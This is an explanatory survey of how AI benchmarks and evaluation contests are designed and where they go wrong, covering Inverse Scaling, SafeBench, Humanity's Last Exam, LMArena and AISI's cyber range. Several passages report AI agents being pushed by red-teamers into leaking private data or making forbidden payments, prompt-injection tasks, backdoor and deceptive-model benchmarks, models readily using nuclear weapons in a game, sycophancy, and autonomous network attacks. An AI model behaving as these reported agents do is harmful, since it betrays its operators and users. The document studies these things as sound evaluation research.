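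The contest offered $250,000 in prizes: one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. An entry consisted of at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it.

Someone who tries enough questions on GPT-3 will eventually find some that its larger versions happen to get wrong. The organisers therefore also ran entries on models that entrants couldn't use, including unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla series. They also had contractors answer at least 50 questions from each winning task to check the answer keys. A faulty key can easily create the appearance of inverse scaling, because better models disagree with wrong answers more often. The contractors agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time on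 every winning task.

The contest had two rounds so that first-round entrants could improve their work after seeing reviews and results. It drew 99 submissions, more than 80 of them unique. The judges gave 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prize. Many entries showed inverse scaling, but none made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. Each third prize was $5,000, so the contest paid out $55,000 of the $250,000.

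McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for what the winners had found:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | 4 | The model must end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models prefer "fonder". |
| The model imitates common errors | 1 | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog, so he has no pet. Larger models reject this valid argument. |
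| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | The model must say whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Larger models lean towards "dog". |
| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | 2 | In every example, good bets win and bad bets lose. Larger models then approve of a bad bet that won. |

The betting task, Hindsight Neglect, shows how simple these tasks were. The prompt describes ten bets and states whether each was the right decision. Then comes David, who had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, took the bet and won. On average, the bet was worth

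0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

so David made a bad decision. Small models answered more or less at random. Larger ones picked up the pattern in the examples, in which everyone who won had decided well, and got the question wrong consistently.

The organisers published the winning tasks, so other researchers could try them on bigger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose again as model size increased, and on one it improved throughout.

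Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier, distracting task. On this account, a small model can do neither and guesses, a medium-sized model does the easier task and gets the wrong answer, and a large model does the intended one. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the decline on the remaining four tasks. Three of their curves became U-shaped and the other went flat.

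A U-shaped curve doesn't mean that the large model has solved the task. One of the six, Resisting Correction, asks a model to copy a sentence without fixing its typo, and the largest PaLM model still did no better at this than the smallest. OpenAI's GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the argument about John's pets, but it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the task with the altered quotations. The trend reversed in the other direction on Prompt Injection, where the model has to copy or capitalise a sentence that contains a new command, without obeying that command. Performance improved with size at first, then got worse as models became better at following commands.

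The contest found simple tasks, easy for people, on which models from several companies failed in much the same way. But the organisers made a mistake in asking for a downward slope, because a slope depends on which sizes of model are available to test. Testing on secret models protected against the quirks of GPT-3, but even the most heavily trained of them had used less than twice as much computing power as the largest GPT-3. The check could therefore show that a trend was common among the models of the time, but it gave little evidence about much larger ones. McKenzie and colleagues accept that even the direction of a trend in smaller models may not hold in larger ones.

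### SafeBench

SafeBench, a contest that ran from March 2024 to April 2025, was open to completed benchmarks or, at a minimum, thorough write-ups with code. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* announces eight winners from nearly a hundred entries. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences provided the $250,000 in prize money.

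| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving 40 professional-level hacking puzzles |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents resist commands hidden in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that read images |
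| Poser | $20,000 | Detecting deceptive models by examining their internals |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding and correcting errors in biology lab instructions |

The criterion about the benefits of progress suits AgentDojo, because a model that resists more attacks is safer to use. It suits Cybench less well, because a higher score means the model is better at hacking. Cybench helps people monitor that danger, but a developer who trained models to do well on it would make the danger worse. Under the contest rules, entrants were to separate safety clearly from general capability, but at least three of the eight winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench) measure a capability that could be dangerous. This makes progress an awkward criterion for judging those three, though it isn't a fault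 in the benchmarks.

Cybench has the most documented use. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used it by the time of the award. AI Measurement Science, a Stanford group, keeps a database of results for individual questions, which includes results for eight models on all 40 Cybench tasks. In August 2025, xAI reported its Grok 4 model's scores on Cybench, AgentDojo and BioLP-bench.

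Little of this was due to the prize. SafeBench accepted any benchmark published after the contest opened, and several testers had adopted Cybench before it won anything. AgentDojo was also already well known. Invariant Labs, which built it with the university ETH Zurich, had presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. SafeBench was good at identifying useful benchmarks and may have brought them more users, but it's much less clear that it led anyone to build one.

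### Asking for ideas

ChinaTalk's 2026 contest for evaluations of foreign policy advice asked for much less than a finished benchmark. ChinaTalk told readers they needed no AI experience, so diplomats and historians who know what good advice looks like but can't program could enter. Entries were due on 1 September. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided the $25,000 in prize money, according to ChinaTalk's contest page.

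Entrants could submit a concept alone, and in the launch interview ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, offered to try to match good ideas with technical partners and resources. But according to the call for entries, the best submissions would include at least some of the test material. That preference seems right, because most of the design work comes after the initial idea. For example, one of ChinaTalk's own suggestions is to score models against declassified American intelligence estimates and see whether they would have predicted the split between China and the Soviet Union. Turning that into a test requires choosing the documents, deciding what information the model may have and specifying how to mark its answers.

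John Chen, one of the judges, advised entrants to ask what they want to evaluate and what their design actually evaluates. His own experiments with *Civilization V* show why the two can differ. Some of the models he put in charge of civilisations readily used nuclear weapons, which might mean they were reckless or just playing a game. Chen therefore told the models in one variation to consider the ethics of nuclear weapons, and in another that they were governing a real civilisation through the game. The ethical reminder had some effect, but telling them the civilisation was real had none. Even with everything combined, no model reliably gave up the weapons. These variations bring the observation closer to a test, but Chen admits that they aren't a clean control, and Florian Brand, the other guest, pointed out that the models may not have believed they were governing anything real.

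ChinaTalk doesn't appear to have announced any winners by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether newcomers produced usable designs. But it has published the results of the contest it ran the same summer for essays and other projects about China and technology, which give a good idea of what judging involves.

ChinaTalk received 379 pitches from 191 people and approved 67 of them. It paid their authors $250 each to go ahead, received 57 finished entries and gave 25 prizes. About 18% of the pitches were approved, while 44% of the finished entries won a prize, so most of the selection happened at the pitch stage. Nearly half of the finished entries came from people who had never published in an outlet for the general public.

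ChinaTalk had told entrants not to write with AI, but Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 28% of the text in the final round as probably AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and a share of the text doesn't show how many entrants broke the rule. Schneider noticed that many writers with original ideas and their own reporting had used AI only for the last few paragraphs, where he found the drop in quality obvious.

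Asking entrants in a contest of ideas for a short pitch first saves the judges a lot of reading, but short pitches are also the easiest kind of entry to generate in bulk with AI. ChinaTalk had a similar problem with online data trackers, which AI has made almost effortless to build. It responded by expecting much more from entries that only collected data.

### An essay contest that tried to change minds

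Open Philanthropy (2023) had a harder judging problem, because its essays were about the future. It offered $225,000 for essays on one of two probabilities. The first was the probability that someone develops *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less) by 2043. The second was the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, given that someone develops AGI by 2070.

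Because nobody could check whether an essay's answers were correct, the judges based two-thirds of its mark on how far it uncovered considerations that changed their beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts involved. The judges were Open Philanthropy staff, and before the contest their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs, much as the Inverse Scaling organisers withheld some of their models from entrants.

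A rule like this makes clear that the sponsor is paying for changes in the judges' estimates. It is a flawed measure of an essay's quality, because a persuasive bad argument moves a judge as far as a good one. An essay that gave excellent reasons for what the panel already believed would also struggle to win. The announcement did not commit the judges to publishing how far their estimates moved, although that would have been the best evidence of whether the contest achieved its aim.

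The contest also had a more modest purpose, which it could achieve even if it changed nobody's mind. The Future Fund's earlier and much larger competition had collapsed, and Open Philanthropy hoped that people who had already begun essays for it would finish and publish them.

### Bounties

A bounty pays a set price for each acceptable piece of work, so the organisers don't have to choose a single best entry. In late 2023 METR asked the public for difficult tasks for testing AI agents, and offered separate payments for ideas, detailed specifications and working tasks that the contributor had already tested. The UK AI Security Institute began a similar programme in 2024. It asked for written proposals first, then paid selected applicants to build their tests.

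Bounties suit testers who already know what is missing. METR knew that it needed long tasks with a clear pass mark, so outsiders could tell in advance whether a task was likely to qualify. A bounty for "something important that we haven't thought of" would be hard to price. Because ideas are easy to come up with, it also helps to split the payment by stage, so that most of the money can go to people who have made something work.

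### Predicting the results of a test

Entrants in the Stanford contest predict whether AI systems answered existing questions correctly. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, each entry is a program that receives the text of a question and a description of an AI system, including its developer, release date, harness and reasoning effort. The program returns the probability that the system answered correctly, without running the system. For each submission, AIMS draws a new set of up to 1,000 recorded answers that it has never released and compares the predictions with them. The questions in these sets don't appear in the training data AIMS gives entrants.

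AIMS grades the predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and result. A program that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25 on every system.

Suppose that one of the systems gets 80% of the questions right. A program that knows this, and nothing else, can predict 0.8 every time and score

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

To score below 0.16, the program has to distinguish hard questions from easy ones. AIMS calculates a separate score for each system and doesn't let entrants choose the systems, so a program can't do well by relying on the systems whose results are easiest to guess.

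A program that accurately predicted benchmark results would help people write new benchmarks. Before paying to run any questions, they could discard those that every system will solve and keep those that a system will solve about half the time, which reveal the most about its ability. They would still have to decide whether the questions measured anything worth knowing, because a program might accurately predict the results of a bad benchmark, for example by learning which answer formats cause which models to make mistakes.

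The contest is less vulnerable to the problem that Shieber identified, because its judging rule closely matches what the organisers want. An entrant who found a trick for predicting unseen answers would mostly have solved the task, unless the trick was to extract the hidden answers, which the rules forbid. Entries may use commercial language models, but only with web search turned off. The reward is a workshop presentation and a named place on the resulting paper, and the ten best teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Submissions closed on 30 November 2026, and AIMS scheduled its manual review of the top entries to start the next day.

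### The argument for design contests

The case for a contest like ChinaTalk's has four premises: good ideas for tests are scattered among many people, a prize will get people to submit them, judges can recognise them, and somebody will then build, check and maintain the tests.

The Inverse Scaling Prize gives decent support to the claim that ideas for tests are scattered among many people. Its winning tasks involved rounding numbers, altered quotations, a dinner of fish tacos and a run of algebra problems with the same answer, and it seems unlikely that one team would have thought of them all. One winner entered anonymously as "The Floating Droid". But researchers had already found several tasks on which larger models did worse without any prize. TruthfulQA, for example, had reported that larger models of the time were more likely to repeat common misconceptions. The pool of possible designers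 is also small for some subjects, and few people without laboratory experience could have thought of BioLP-bench or written it.

A prize draws out ideas only if people wouldn't have developed them anyway. The Inverse Scaling entries had an unusual format and a narrow purpose, so most of them probably wouldn't exist without the contest. SafeBench is weaker evidence that prizes lead to new work, since it rewarded benchmarks that research groups were publishing anyway. Its $250,000 comes to about $2,500 for each of nearly a hundred entries, too little to pay for much of a benchmark, so entrants and their employers bore most of the cost. This is a bargain for the sponsor, but it also suggests that many entrants had other reasons to do the work.

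Even careful judges can miss a serious flaw. In Modus Tollens, the Inverse Scaling task about John's pets, the right answer to all 1,236 questions was "Yes". Small models scored close to 100% and most of the larger ones close to 0%, but these scores don't show whether the larger models reasoned badly or were merely inclined to say "No" to questions of this type. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their judges had graphs, secret models and human answers to go by, far more than most contests provide, but none of it would have exposed this flaw. Adding some invalid arguments, to which the right answer was "No", would have exposed it.

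Readers found another possible flaw after the winners were announced. In the published example of Prompt Injection, every sentence began with a lower-case letter except the one that contained the new command. When a reader changed that capital letter, one of OpenAI's models handled the example correctly. The task may still have measured a real weakness, but the inconsistent capitalization could have caused some of the failures. Judges who see only a description of a test cannot notice a flaw like this.

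The premise about building and maintaining the tests has the least support. Inverse Scaling did fairly well here, because two first-round winners came back with improved datasets and the organisers released everything. But a prize is a single payment for finished work, while a benchmark needs maintenance for as long as people use it, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. All eight SafeBench winners are public, which helps outsiders find errors but also lets the answers get into training data. An organiser could probably get a better benchmark by holding back part of each prize for a year and paying it once another team had run the test and the winner had fixed any problems that team found.

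Other ways of paying for tests have different weaknesses. A grant pays people before they do the work, so it can support those who can't afford to work for months on the chance of a prize, and it can cover maintenance. But the funder has to choose based on a proposal and a reputation, which favours people it already knows. Commissioning experts makes sense once the tester knows what sort of questions to ask, but the supply of experts is limited. Brand says in the ChinaTalk interview that test makers moved from undergraduates to doctoral students to leading experts, and that models have repeatedly been right where the expert who wrote the question was wrong.

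Generating tests automatically is cheaper than any of these, but language models are currently much better at producing variations on a test than at designing a useful one. Claude wrote the crises for Schneider's PresidentBench without much trouble. When METR asked models to design whole evaluations, however, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Contests are most useful at the start of test design, when nobody has a list of failures to look for and a hundred odd guesses from strangers help more than one careful plan. Stanford's contest is an exception because it can help later, when a tester has too many questions and must choose among them. Between those two stages, turning a clever idea into a test whose right answer isn't always "Yes" is a job for salaried staff.

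## Crowds as a source of questions, failures and votes

Outsiders can also contribute to a test whose design is already settled. The organisers decide what an entry should look like and how to mark it, then ask thousands of people for questions, examples of a model going wrong, or votes on which of two answers is better. This brings in knowledge that no small team has. But neither the participants nor their submissions are a random sample, so each method skews the results in its own way.

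### Questions that models had to fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, mostly at doctoral level. One question is how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. The Center for AI Safety built HLE with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, because leading models already scored over 90% on older exams.

To collect questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI paid for the prizes, and organisers from Scale AI and the Center judged the entries.

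Contributors had to supply a question with a short, checkable answer and an explanation. The submission software tested the question on several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Expert reviewers shortlisted the best of these, and reviewers and organisers chose which to accept in a second round. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

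The version released in January 2025 had 3,000 questions. Scale Labs describes a public set of 2,700, with others kept private. The public set shrank to 2,500 after readers reported problems and the organisers removed questions that a web search could answer.

TechRadar's *Could you pass 'Humanity’s Last Exam'?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.3% on the 3,000-question version and its o1 scored 9.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% in November 2025, according to The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. By 12 February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The record is probably higher now, since much stronger models have come out. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often confuse scores on the full set with those on the text-only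 questions, which are generally higher. It also warns that agents with web search may score too high because copies of the exam are online.

### Why the first scores were so low

The organisers had thrown out the questions that the models could answer, so low first scores were inevitable. Phan and colleagues call the low accuracy "partially by design". Many people nevertheless took the scores as a measure of how far AI was from human expertise.

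Suppose a model and a human expert each answer 1,000 questions, and each misses a random 100. The organisers throw out the 900 that the model solved. On the 100 that remain, the model scores zero and the expert scores about 90%, although they are equally good. If the organisers had thrown out the questions that the expert solved, the scores would have been reversed.

Live Science says that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. Even if that is right, most of the gap between that score and o1's 8.3% on the final version can't be separated from the effect of the filter. The models scored above zero because their answers vary between attempts and they sometimes guess correctly.

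The later rise to 48.4% is better evidence of progress, since nobody used the newer models to choose the questions. But some of the rise would have happened without any progress, because a new model no better than o1 would still solve some questions that the older models happened to miss.

### How the filter collects wrong answers

A question also looks hard for a model if its answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. It fails 95 of those, and it appears to fail all 50 questions with wrong keys because its answers don't match the keys. The filter keeps these 145 questions, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%.

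In general, if e is the share of wrong keys at the start and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions,

share of wrong keys after the filter = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The calculation assumes that the model never matches a wrong key, and that wrong keys are no more common among difficult questions than among easy ones. Dropping the first assumption makes little difference. If the model matched 10 of the 50 wrong keys, the share would be 30%. The model's accuracy matters far more, because this filter selects more heavily for mistakes as models improve. The share is about 10% with a model that solves half the sound questions and 72% with one that solves 98% of them.

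Review can undo the damage, but it has to be very good. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a sound question.

| Wrong keys that reviewers catch | Questions left | Wrong keys left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| 30% | 130 | 35 | 27% |
| 60% | 115 | 20 | 17% |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 5% |

Reviewers have to catch nine out of ten wrong answer keys to get back to the 5% that the organisers started with. That is difficult when they can stop after five minutes on a doctoral-level question.

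The error rate among HLE's submissions isn't known. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys, and the models' answers matched none of those keys, those attempts would have made up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to review. This is only an illustration, because the attempts weren't 70,000 different questions. Contributors could reword a question until the models failed it, and the final version might be harder or just ambiguous.

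### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, published an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions from HLE, which it conducted with one of its own agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while about 20% depended on interpretation.

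One question that FutureHouse criticised was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element that may not be a gas and has only ever been made a few atoms at a time. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong for a sensible answer.

FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse's error rate calls for some caution, because an answer that contradicts a published paper isn't always wrong and FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could find mistakes. The rate also covers only chemistry and biology, so it can't be applied to the mathematics questions, the largest group in HLE.

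The organisers responded in an appendix to their paper, reporting that experts in their own reviews disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Relying on a single reviewer would have given 25%, so some of the errors a quick audit finds may be the reviewer's own mistakes. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting. Their figures are much lower than FutureHouse's, but 15% is a serious problem for a test on which the leading models may be only a few points apart.

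In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each question, answer and explanation, the team ran several models eight times on each question, and its own specialists made the final decisions. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. It could not settle the other 689, often because the answer depended on an unstated convention or on expertise the team didn't have.

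These figures make HLE look worse than it is, because many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team changed the wording or answer of roughly 26% of the text-only questions, judging by models' results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on those questions and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions, which implies a share of 9.95 / 38.0 if its results on the other questions stayed the same. The figures for most of the other models give nearly the same share.

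| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The corrections raised every score but did not change the ranking, except to break a tie. Evidence from rebuilt image benchmarks likewise suggests that rankings tend to hold when all the scores change. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its rivals, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

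The new scores may be somewhat too high, though. The team used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so a wrong answer key would attract attention only if the models disagreed with it. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same bias, because it covered only problems that the company's model tended to fail.

Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers must say what share of words gets accepted if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because rounding differs between the two steps on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had watched the program run might well prefer the original. The question should have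 specified whether it was about theory or real hardware.

### Everyday questions that models still miss

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary prompts, some with images, that test 20 basic abilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the exam is meant to test whether a model gets such tasks right every time, even when the wording changes slightly. That goal is closer to pass^k (the chance that every attempt succeeds) than to ordinary accuracy.

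Google is also asking the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Submissions are open until 15 December on Kaggle, its site for data science competitions. HLE used the same filter, but here it is applied to the kind of questions models answer best. Suppose that a model correctly answers 99% of sound everyday questions, and that 1% of submissions have a wrong or ambiguous answer. Out of 1,000 submissions, about 10 sound questions and 10 faulty ones would pass the filter, so about half of the remaining questions would be faulty.

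Faults in everyday questions are easy to find. Checking the colours on a neon sign takes a few seconds, and several people can do it independently. Ambiguity is the greater danger, because two sensible people may count the words on the sign differently.

Even a flawless set of such questions couldn't show how often models fail in everyday use, because people looking for failures will submit whatever puzzles make models fail, such as ones about letters and colours, even if people rarely need a model to solve them. Adding new failures will also lower scores, so a model could improve while its score on the latest version falls. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) adds that the benchmark comes from a company that makes models and is not an independent evaluation. Google reports that leading models have made significant progress on it over the past six months. Outsiders will be able to check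 this more easily on the public questions than on any private ones.

### Research problems that few people can mark

HLE's organisers could mark answers by computer but struggled to make sure the answer key was right. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tried nearly the reverse with *First Proof*. They published ten questions from their own research, which they had already answered without publishing the answers. They encrypted their proofs and released them about a week later, so until then no model could have memorised a solution or found one online.

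The ten questions came from ordinary research, and nobody chose them because a particular model had failed. They still aren't a random sample of mathematics, because each needed a fairly short proof and an author willing to delay publishing it. With only ten questions, the Wilson interval for the success rate of a system that solved six would run from 31% to 83%.

The main difficulty was marking, because each answer to *First Proof* is a proof several pages long that only a few specialists can check. The mathematicians' own proofs helped less than an answer key would, because a valid proof may take a completely different route. OpenAI at first thought that at least six of its model's proofs were likely to be correct, then withdrew one after outside mathematicians examined it. Google DeepMind claimed six correct proofs for its system Aletheia, based on the majority view of the experts it consulted,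 though the experts disagreed about one.

A crowd makes this worse, because anyone can ask a model for a proof in minutes, and a plausible wrong proof may take an expert longer to read than an obviously bad one. If models wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, much of the work would go away, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

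### Counting failures in public

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The best-known public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over three days, 2,244 people tested eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each session lasted 50 minutes. Participants chose from 21 challenges on subjects such as misinformation, security and human rights, without knowing which company's model they were using. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and human graders decided whether it earned points.

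The event produced more than 17,000 conversations, according to Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped to run it. It let people with no special access test models from competing companies in the same room, which was new. But the points made some challenges more attractive than others, and a participant who found something that worked had an incentive to repeat it.

In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a larger competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and about $170,000 in prizes. It tested 22 AI agents, which can act as well as talk. Entrants tried to make them break their operators' rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. AI judges compared each attempt with a description of the violation, and people reviewed disputed cases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues,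 2025) reports that more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

Dividing one number by the other gives about 3.3%, which looks like a failure rate. It is really the success rate of this group of attackers, averaged over beginners' first guesses and experts' hundredth copies of something that already worked. Somebody who keeps trying will do far better. At 3.3% per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

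1 − 0.967^100 ≈ 97%

Real attempts aren't independent, but the researchers' follow-up test supports the same conclusion. When they tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, nearly all of the agents broke their rules in most of the settings within 10 to 100 attempts. Ordinary customers, who aren't attacking the agents, would presumably see such failures far less than 3.3% of the time, but the competition has no data on them.

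Raw counts are even less useful for comparing models. Suppose entrants find 40 failures in 400 attempts on one model and 30 failures in 100 attempts on another. The first model has more failures but a lower failure rate, 10% against 30%. Prizes can easily make the number of attempts this uneven by drawing people to whichever model is easiest to break.

To measure a failure rate, the organisers would have to fix the attempts beforehand and run the same ones on every model, or draw conversations at random from real use. A public event is much better at showing that a failure is possible, because one confirmed case is enough, regardless of how the person who found it was selected.

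### Votes and ratings

Voting avoids the need for an answer key altogether. On LMArena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, using

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two models. This has the same form as an item response model, with an opponent in place of a question. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as other opponents connect them.

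The ratings reflect the preferences of people who visit the site, on the questions they choose to type. Visitors who ask a question because they don't know the answer often can't tell which reply is correct, and may vote for the one that sounds better. LMArena found in 2024 that longer answers and heavier formatting attracted votes, and began to publish ratings that adjust for both. Flattery is harder to adjust for. OpenAI's live comparison had the same weakness when users seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

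A developer can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and random error moves each one's rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published version would look about 15 points better than it is. With 27 versions, the expected boost is about 20 points. A 15-point lead means winning only 52% of votes, but it can move a model up several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard.

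*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena let some companies test unreleased models privately and choose which scores to make public, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To show how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 openly available models together received about 30%. A company with more data on what voters ask and prefer can train its next model to please them.

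LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, including about the share of open models. It said that any developer was welcome to submit more models, and that the process was not unfair just because one company chose to test more versions than another.

That addresses the complaint about access better than it addresses the statistical problem. The chosen score is too high on average even if every company has the same right to test ten versions. A fairly simple remedy is to discard the votes used to choose the version and rate it only on new ones. This would remove the 15 points it gained by luck. If the versions differed in quality, the best one would keep its real lead, and the developer would deserve credit for it.

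New votes don't help if people rated a different version of the model from the one they can use. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place LMArena rating of 1417 for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference.

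## Formal testing for dangerous capabilities

A formal test of a dangerous capability starts from one feared harm, whereas people who vote on answers or submit questions test whatever interests them. The testers describe who might cause the harm and how, look for the step that most limits those people, and write tasks that stand in for that step. They then get the model's best performance on the tasks and compare it with what people can do. Ideally, they have decided beforehand which result would call for action. After the test, somebody has to make a decision and publish the reasons for it.

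One well-documented example is "The Last Ones", a test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that simulates an attack on a company's computer network. Testers call this kind of simulated network a *cyber range*. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish.

### From threat model to result

A *threat model* sets out who could cause what harm with an AI system's help, and by what steps. In the threat model for The Last Ones, an attacker who already has a way into a company's network wants data from a protected internal database, so they give an AI agent access and leave it to work alone. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building cyber ranges like this one because the public puzzles it had been adapting were too simple and had little to do with the risks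 it was modelling. Those were *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which a hacker exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text.

The testers then look for the step where attackers are most constrained, since help with the other steps changes little. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that a capture-the-flag puzzle tests one skill at a time. A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and takes experts hours, days or weeks. A model that could run the whole chain unaided would help attackers who can't find or afford those experts. But AISI may be wrong to treat expert labour as the main constraint. If most attackers fail because security staff notice them, a model that saves labour but sets off alarms would not help them much.

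AISI can't let a model attack a real company, so it needs a *proxy*, a task that stands in for the real one. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. The agent has to map the network, exploit weak software, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take programs apart to see how they work. AISI counts the steps an agent completes, so it can tell how far the agent got even if it never reached the database.

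To elicit the agent's capabilities, AISI gave it standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the result probably understates what it can do. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a set of shorter hacking tasks, which it uses to track progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps models comparable, but a low score under it is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

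The human baseline for The Last Ones, about 20 hours, is only an estimate. AISI has better baselines for the shorter tasks because it timed experts on more than a third of them.

Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Long chains of steps can make progress look sudden. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% success rate at each step to have a 30% chance of finishing, and 98.4% to have a 60% chance. An increase of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the finishing rate. Real steps vary in difficulty. If they were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would complete only about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed 22, which suggests that the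 hardest steps come late in the chain.

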